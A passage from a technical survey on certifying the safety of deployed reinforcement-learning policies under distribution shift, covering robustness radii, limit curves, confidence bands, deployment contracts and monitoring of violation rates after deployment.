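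Researchers in this field want to avoid specifying an ambiguity set in advance. In *From Optimization to Satisficing*, for instance, Ma, Long and Lu (2026) let a seller who knows only roughly what buyers will pay name a revenue target. Some evidence also suggests that the resulting decisions are good. Long and colleagues found better out-of-sample performance in a portfolio problem and a network lot-sizing problem. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that in supervised learning the method generally did better than a fixed radius when researchers tuned both by cross-validation. These comparisons, however, concern the choice of decision. The inequality above holds for every Q by construction, but turning it into a cost for a particular city still requires knowing that city's distance from the data.

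### Limit curves

In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023) certify the whole distribution of losses, because an average can hide harm to a minority. For each probability α, they compute a limit that the next person's loss stays below with probability at least 1 − α. They plot these limits against α as a *limit curve*, with a separate curve for each value of a robustness parameter Γ.

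Here Γ limits the error in the model of the old policy, which may miss factors that influenced past doctors or drivers. For every person and action, the method assumes

1/Γ ≤ true odds of the action / modelled odds of the action ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means the model is exactly right. For larger Γ, the method gives low-loss episodes the smallest weight Γ allows and high-loss episodes the largest. It also sets aside half the data to bound the unknown weight of the next person, which makes the guarantee valid for finite samples.

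Suppose that, according to the model, the old policy in the running example chose the new policy's action one time in four. Each matching episode then counts four times at Γ = 1. The table ignores sampling error.

| Γ | Weight of a safe episode | Weight of a violation | Certified violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5% |
| 1.65 | 2.82 | 5.95 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 20.8% |

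The policy reaches its budget at Γ = 1.65, which serves as a critical radius. This value measures the policy's tolerance for hidden influences on past actions, not for a change of environment. To account for a change of environment, Ek and Zachariah apply a similar limit to the odds of belonging to the target population.

Ek and colleagues advise reporting several curves, from Γ = 1 up to the largest value at which the curve is still informative. They define *informativeness* as the highest probability at which the limit is below the largest possible loss. An informativeness of 90% means that the method can give a limit below that maximum for nine people in ten, and can only give the maximum for the rest.

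The main example uses the same health survey on seafood and mercury, in which 21% of people ate a lot of fish. If all women ate that much, their average blood mercury would be about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guidance limit of 8. However, the limit curves certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8 at Γ = 1, and about 50% at Γ = 3. For low consumption, the figure is about 95% at every Γ from 1 to 3. The choice of Γ in this range therefore changes the certified figure for high consumption, but not which diet has the higher figure.

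In a simulation with a hidden factor and a true Γ of 2, the curve for Γ = 1 was invalid. The curves for Γ = 2 and Γ = 3 were valid, but the Γ = 3 curve was very conservative even after the sample grew from 250 to 1,000. For two of the three past policies, informativeness stayed near 90% at every Γ. The third very rarely chose some actions, so some episodes counted up to 56 times, and informativeness fell to just above 60% at Γ = 3.

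The Γ at which a curve stops being informative depends on how often the old policy took the relevant actions, not on how wrong the model of that policy is. Raising Γ until the curve becomes uninformative is a sensible way to decide how much to print, but it does not show that the last informative Γ is realistic.

### The premium rule

Besides their estimate from the Michigan cities, Blanchet and colleagues offer a way to choose the radius from a plot of the best worst-case reward against the radius. They treat the drop in this reward from its value at radius zero as an insurance premium. The decision maker sets the largest premium they would accept, then uses the largest radius whose premium does not exceed that limit.

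For a cost, the premium is the rise in the certified value. In the running example, an operator who accepts a rise of five percentage points gets a radius of 0.0207. That rise equals the gap between the nominal cost and the budget, so the rule gives the critical radius.

The rule measures how much protection adds to the certified cost, but gives no evidence about how much protection is necessary. Like any rule that uses only the log, it gives the same radius whether the policy will run in the city where the log was collected or in a very different one. It also gives different policies different radii, even if they will run in the same city. With a premium of five points, a policy that violates its constraint in 1% of logged episodes gets a radius of 0.059, nearly three times that of the 5% policy.

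The premium could also mean either the fall in the worst-case value or the operator's actual loss if the environment doesn't change. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the actual loss is smaller. In Michigan it was close to zero, since policies trained at radii from 0 to 0.4 had almost the same value under the original distribution. When the violation rate is the only criterion, the actual loss is exactly zero because every radius selects the same policy, so a rule based on that loss would allow an unlimited radius.

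Blanchet and colleagues defend the rule as a way to get the most protection for a given sacrifice. They concede that the policy can cost more than certified if the shift exceeds the chosen radius, but argue that the non-robust policy would then do much worse. That is a reasonable argument for training a policy this way, but not for certifying one, because a certificate has to bound the cost of the policy that will actually run.

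### A band for the whole curve

So far we have treated the curve as known, but an analyst has to estimate it from n episodes. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the estimate at one fixed radius is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a confidence limit at a radius chosen in advance. A reader who may look up any radius needs a *uniform band*, a curve that lies above the true one at all radii at once with, say, 95% probability.

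For a violation rate, a uniform confidence band is no wider than a pointwise one. The whole curve depends on one unknown number, the violation rate under P, and a higher rate raises the curve at every radius. With a thousand episodes, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 6.2%, so the curve that starts at 6.2% is an upper band that holds at all radii simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Radius (nats) | Estimated curve | 95% upper band, n = 1,000 |
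|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.0207 | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.070 | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% |

The band reaches the budget at about 0.011 nats, so the analyst can claim with 95% confidence only that the critical radius is at least that large, which is about half the estimate. With a hundred thousand episodes, the lower limit rises to 0.0195. The correction matters most when the log contains no violations. The estimated critical radius is then infinite, but with a thousand episodes the exact binomial upper limit on the violation rate is 0.3%, so the analyst can claim a critical radius of only 0.26 nats.

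Costs with many possible values are harder to handle because the curve depends mostly on the variance at small radii and on the worst few episodes at large ones. One solution is to bound the whole distribution of costs. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a thousand episodes and 95% confidence, the true probability of exceeding any given cost is at most 3.9 percentage points above the logged frequency. If costs are bounded, raising the lowest-cost 3.9% of episodes to the maximum possible cost and recomputing the curve therefore gives a valid band. This band is loose, and for the violation rate it would start at 8.9% instead of 6.2%.

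Another solution is to compute limits at a fixed list of radii and divide the 5% error allowance among them. With 20 radii, each limit must hold with 99.75% confidence, which requires a margin of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.64. Since the curve never falls as the radius grows, the limit at each listed radius also covers the radii between it and the previous one.

Limit curves raise the same issue. The guarantee of Ek and colleagues holds separately for each α and each stated Γ, so its confidence level does not apply to a point chosen because it is the most striking on the curves.

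### Choosing a radius after seeing the curve

Publishing the whole curve of certified cost against radius makes it easy to pick a radius at which the policy passes. Every policy with a nominal cost below the budget passes at some positive radius, so an analyst who chooses the radius after seeing the curve can certify any such policy. For example, an operator who needs a certificate may learn that the policy passes only up to a radius of 0.0207 nats, and then sincerely find 0.02 nats more plausible than 0.03.

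Choosing the radius this way also invalidates the statistical guarantee. Suppose the analyst always adopts the estimated critical radius and reports a certified rate of exactly 10%. The bound is false whenever the true violation rate under P is higher than the estimate, which happens about half the time. Even a 95% confidence limit at each radius may not help if the limits at different radii can fail separately, because the analyst is likely to choose a radius where the limit is too low.

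Defenders of the method reply that either of two precautions removes the problem. The analyst can commit to a radius before seeing the curve, for example in a registered protocol, in which case an ordinary confidence limit at that radius is enough. Or the analyst can publish a uniform band, which is valid at any radius, however it is chosen.

Both precautions restore the stated confidence, but they deal with motivated choice differently. A commitment prevents the analyst from adjusting the radius to the result, though an analyst who has seen the curves of similar policies can still guess which radius will pass. With a band, the analyst can still argue for a convenient radius, but a sceptical reader can check the cost at a larger one.

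Neither precaution is enough if it covers only the radius. The same policy has a critical radius of 0.0207 nats when any variable may change and 1.61 nats when only the weather may. Computing both and publishing only the second is a much bigger choice than choosing a different radius on one curve. A protocol therefore has to fix the distance and the variables that may change as well as the radius, and an analyst who relies on a band has to publish one for every version of the curve they computed.

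## What a certificate says when the radius is a guess

Committing to a radius in advance, or publishing a uniform band, keeps people from choosing the radius to get the certificate they want. But the guarantee applies only if the deployment distribution Q lies within the radius, and neither practice gives any reason to believe that it does. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states its dependence on such conditions unusually plainly. It bounds the risk after a shift by the training risk plus the product of a sensitivity term and a shift radius, and it gives small counterexamples in which an assumption fails and the bound no longer holds.

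An operator usually wants something unconditional, namely the probability that the policy will cost more than the certified amount.

### From a condition to a probability

A certified cost can be too low for only two reasons. Either an unlucky log made the estimate of the worst case too low, or Q lies farther than r from P. Therefore

Pr(certificate is wrong) ≤ sampling error + Pr(shift exceeds r).

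With a thousand logged episodes, the policy in the running example meets its 10% budget at 95% confidence for any radius up to about 0.011 nats. If there is a 10% chance that the new city lies farther away than that, the violation rate exceeds the budget with probability at most 5% + 10% = 15%. This bound holds however the two errors are related, and it drops to 14.5% if they are independent.

The 5% and the 10% are different kinds of probability. The 5% comes from a sampling theorem and describes how often repeated logs of the same size would mislead the analyst. The 10% is about which city comes next. If the new city is exchangeable with nine earlier ones, the conformal rank rule supports the 10%, because the new city's distance exceeds the largest of the nine with a probability of at most 10%. An expert's record of 90% ranges that were right nine times in ten gives weaker support, since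 the new city may be harder to judge than the earlier cases. Otherwise the 10% is a degree of belief that the operator can reasonably act on but a regulator has no particular reason to share.

More data does not help much either. Raising the sampling confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers the total from 15% only to 10.1%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. A report gives the probability of a disaster X on the condition that its own argument A is sound. The overall probability is

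Pr(X) = Pr(X | A)·Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A)·Pr(not A).

In their example, the reported risk of a disaster is one in a billion. If the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

For the certificate, let X be a violation rate above 10% and A the claim that the city lies within the radius. The first term is at most 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. The second is 10% times the chance of X in a city outside the radius. If X holds in every such city, the total is again at most 14.5%, but if it holds in only one in five, the total is at most 6.5%. So evidence about violation rates in distant cities can matter as much as evidence about how far away those cities are.

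Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate these terms accurately, but argue that even crude values can change the conclusion. They base their values on track records. For example, they cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. An operator could similarly count how often its earlier radii turned out to be too small. They also recommend adding a second, independent argument. If the operator also tests the policy on a closed track, and each argument independently has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%.

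### When the shift exceeds the radius

If a city lies outside the ball, a weaker bound still holds at the city's true distance. Cauchois and colleagues prove this for prediction sets. Let g(β, ρ) be the lowest possible coverage within divergence ρ of a population with coverage β. Their method makes the sets large enough that g(β, ρ) equals the target at the guessed divergence ρ. If the true divergence is ρ*, the coverage is still at least g(β, ρ*), apart from a correction that vanishes as the sample grows.

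If a missed answer counts as a violation, the worst-case violation rate is the cost curve evaluated at the true distance. The policy certified at 10% for a radius of 0.0207 nats may therefore reach 15% if the city's true distance is 0.070 nats.

For chi-square divergence there is a closed form. With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2,

g(β, ρ) = β − √(2ρ·β(1 − β)),

or zero if that is negative. (The paper prints this formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but it matches the halved version, which is also the paper's own definition of chi-square divergence.) The loss of coverage therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, and a shift four times as large as the guess at most doubles it. In the running example, a chi-square radius of 0.026 allows a violation rate of 10% and a radius of 0.105 allows 15%.

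Cauchois and colleagues call this "graceful degradation", which is fair if the guess is roughly right. If an operator assumes a radius of 0.0207 nats and the true divergence is twice that, the rate is at most 12.4%. But the theorem requires a finite divergence, so it gives no protection against outcomes that were impossible under P. In problems with many steps, the damage can also build up quickly, as it did with the costly state that never appeared in the log.

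A city can also be far outside the ball and still stay within budget. In the engineer's example, it rains in 20% of logged episodes, and violations are more common in rain. In a city where it rains 60% of the time but nothing else differs, the violation rate is 7.5%. That city is 0.38 nats from P, about 18 times the critical radius.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* therefore distinguishes between the smallest radius that gives containment with the required probability and the smallest radius at which the cost bound holds with that probability. In the rainy city, a ball needs a radius of 0.38 nats to contain Q but only 0.0057 nats to cover the violation rate under Q.

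### Objections to distance as a measure of change

Critics of a radius based on past sites, such as the Michigan estimate, object that the next site may be of a different kind. The analyst can at least quantify the effect of this doubt. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if new cases come from a distribution within total variation ρ of the calibration distribution, a guarantee with probability 1 − α still holds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ. The same argument works when each case is a whole city. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the next city belongs to a different population, a 95% guarantee of containment falls to 85% at worst. But the analyst also has to guess ρ, and that guess is about cities instead of episodes.

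KL balls also exclude new kinds of event. To account for them, an analyst can switch to total variation or Wasserstein distance, or keep the KL ball and reserve part of the budget for events missing from the log. Suppose every new event is a violation. If new events make up 1% of episodes, the critical radius for the other 99% falls from 0.0207 to 0.0143 nats. At 2% it falls to 0.0089, and at 5.3% it reaches zero. The reserve therefore works only when new events are rare, and the analyst cannot tell from the log how rare they are.

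Changes that have nothing to do with cost can inflate the distance. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) compares ordinary tests for distribution shift with its own test, RADAR, which checks whether an existing decision has become worse than the best alternative by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment, the decision divides capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of products represent units of demand. The researchers replaced some kinds of clothing with others but kept each group's share the same, so the old decision remained the best. At the largest such shift, a test for any change in distribution raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while RADAR raised one in 6% of them.

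They also studied Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard change detector was above its threshold at every monitoring time, but RADAR first crossed its threshold in June 2016. The plan that replaced the old zones cut workload imbalance by 43%, so a much better plan was available by then.

However, RADAR measures regret, while a safety budget limits cost. The best available policy can still violate its constraint too often. The natural remedy for a certificate is to measure the distance between the distributions of cost alone. Cauchois and colleagues rely on the *data-processing inequality*, which states that the divergence between the distributions of a score never exceeds the divergence between the full distributions. In the rainy city, measuring cost alone reduces the distance from 0.38 to 0.0057 nats.

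For a violation rate, however, this remedy is circular. If the cost is 0 or 1, assuming that its distribution lies within 0.0207 nats of the logged one is the same as assuming that the violation rate is between about 1.3% and 10%, so the certificate assumes its own conclusion. Distances over weather and traffic include changes that don't affect violations, but they are still useful because people may know something about the weather in a new city before they know anything about violations there.

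Finally, the worst distribution in a ball may be unlike any that occurs in practice. Li and colleagues note that much of the theory controls the worst case over a set and does not describe performance in any particular target environment. Under the random-shift model of Jin and colleagues, a typical shift can change the violation rate far less than the worst case does. If a shift of 0.070 nats comes from independent changes in the weights of 100 equally common groups, the violation rate typically moves by at most 0.8 percentage points. It would have to move about six standard deviations to exceed 10%, whereas the worst case at that distance is 15%.

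The worst case is still the right standard against people who exploit a policy, and it is closer to the truth when the whole shift has one large cause, such as bad drainage. It is probably far too pessimistic for ordinary differences between similar cities. An analyst who uses the random-shift model instead still has to guess the size of the shift, and also has to guess its kind.

### Naming the conditions instead

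Two methods from 2026 do without a radius. They specify the conditions under which a policy has to work, and certify it under those.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, write the conditions into a *deployment contract* with four parts:

1. a distribution over operating conditions, which in their tests is 70% nominal and 30% stress, such as sensor noise, delays and drift
2. the highest acceptable probability of failure, 5%
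3. an error level for the certification itself, 10%
4. a conventional controller to fall back on.

A neural network predicts each policy's failure risk from simulated stress tests. The method then adds a conformal margin computed from 500 calibration policies. It deploys the policy if the total is at most 5% and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%. Otherwise, it abstains and uses the fallback controller.

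A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated scenarios drawn from the contract. The method guarantees that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%, so if it deploys half of all policies, up to a fifth of those deployed could be unsafe. The proof assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, that the calibration scenarios are fresh, that the network was fixed beforehand, and that the failure limit is below 50%. The calibration policies came from 18 training configurations and 28 random seeds, so a policy trained quite differently might not be exchangeable with them.

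Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on a standard simulation of a chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, and 88.6% of all policies received a definite decision, compared with 8.6% and 79.8% for the best competing method. When conditions departed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe policies rose to 7.2%. At 30% it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. A departure from the contract thus has a similar effect to a shift beyond the radius.

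The mixture in the contract also matters. A policy that fails in 5% of contract scenarios might have all its failures under stress, in which case its failure rate would rise to 16.7% if deployment were all stress. That limit is still much tighter than the one from a KL ball. An all-stress deployment is 1.20 nats from the contract, and a KL ball of that radius allows a failure rate of about 62%.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) consider a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor and cannot inspect it. They choose a grid of noise levels for the policy's observations and actions and run 10,000 simulated episodes at each point. An episode fails if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds its safety limit. For each point they compute an exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate, dividing the error allowance among the points so that all the bounds hold simultaneously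 with 90% confidence. The points where the bound is at most 5% make up the policy's *operational design domain*.

They tested 12 policies, one from each of four training algorithms on each of three robot tasks. Even without noise, only two passed. A third, which steers a simulated car, narrowly failed.

| Noise on the car policy | Observed failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
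| Gaussian, actions, level 0.05 | 4.4% | 4.9% | Pass |
| Gaussian, observations, level 0.05 | 74.1% | 75.1% | Fail |
| Bounded, observations, level 0.06 | 4.7% | 5.2% | Fail |

Sampling error could easily account for the difference between the first two rows, so the policy's domain has an irregular boundary that depends partly on chance. The third row is more worrying because the grid has no point between 0 and 0.05 for this kind of noise, and the failure rate climbs from under 5% to 74% somewhere in that gap. No bound covers a sensor with a noise level of 0.02, which falls between the two points. The last row shows that a noise level, like a radius, means little unless we know what kind of change it measures.

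Both methods replace a guess in nats with conditions that an engineer can check, such as whether a sensor's noise stays below a stated level. But neither protects against conditions that nobody listed, whereas a ball covers unlisted changes as long as they are small. The better choice depends on whether the operator can list what might change. So far the evidence for both comes only from simulation. Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative", and GS and colleagues write that their method still needs a test in a real deployment.

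### Testing the radius after deployment

Once the policy is running, episodes come from Q, and the operator can use them to check the guessed radius. After each episode, the operator computes the likelihood ratio of Q to P for the episodes so far. Under Q, the logarithm of this ratio grows on average by KL(Q, P) per episode, which is the distance in nats. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the operator waits until the ratio reaches 20, whose logarithm is about 3.0. Detecting a shift of r nats therefore takes about 3.0/r episodes. At the critical radius of 0.0207 nats, this is about 145 episodes, with about 14 violations instead of the seven expected from the logged data.

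This figure is optimistic because it assumes the operator knows which Q to look for and has estimated P precisely. It also shows only that the violation rate is no longer 5%. To show that the rate has passed the budget, the operator has to test against 10%. One way is to keep a running score that starts at 1, multiply it by 1.5 after each violation and by 0.944 after each safe episode, and stop the policy if the score reaches 20. As long as the rate is 10% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

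These multipliers work best when the true rate is 15%. The table gives the approximate average time to an alarm when the multipliers suit the true rate.

| True violation rate | Distance from P (nats) | Episodes until alarm | Violations above budget by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.029 | 5,500 | 55 |
| 12% | 0.038 | 1,400 | 28 |
| 15% | 0.070 | 245 | 12 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 67 | 7 |

A policy just past its critical radius is the hardest to detect, and it does the most excess harm before the alarm. The operator can reduce this harm by stopping the policy at the earlier sign, when the rate is clearly above 5%, but will then sometimes stop a policy that is still within budget.

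The operator can also try to confirm that the policy is within budget. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how much data this takes. If the true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, 179 cases give an 80% chance that an exact 95% bound falls below the limit. At those rates, after about 180 episodes in the new city, the operator can probably replace the original certificate with a direct bound on the cost under Q, which needs no radius. The requirement grows steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. For fifty groups that must all be certified together, it is 450 cases per group at a true rate of 5% and 13,407 at 9%. The guessed radius matters most before the operator has enough data, and wherever outcomes are slow to arrive. If inspectors check only one episode in ten for violations, collecting the data takes ten times as long.

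Features such as weather and traffic are available immediately, but they are a poor substitute for outcomes. In the city where it rains 60% of the time, a monitor that tracks the weather would raise an alarm after about eight independent observations, probably meaning eight days rather than eight journeys, even though the policy is within budget there. In a city with the usual weather but worse drainage, the same monitor would never raise an alarm, however many violations occurred. The distance between recorded features can never exceed the full distance from P to Q, so it can show that the guessed radius is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough.

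Sampling noise adds to the difficulty. With 100 categories of episode, a thousand logged episodes and a thousand new ones, two identical cities would appear on average about 0.099 nats apart, nearly five times the critical radius. Subtracting this average still leaves random error with a standard deviation of about 0.014 nats.

For these reasons, several recent systems monitor cost instead of distance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) cites evidence that shift detectors can fail silently or raise too many alarms. Its controller instead switches to a safe fallback when a certified upper bound on the current risk becomes too high. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the running risk, which is averaged over the whole period since deployment and so responds slowly to a late change. If the violation rate is 5% for the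 first thousand episodes and then jumps to 15%, the running average takes another thousand episodes to reach 10%. The average over a window of the most recent 250 episodes would reach 10% after about 125, but it would be a much noisier estimate.
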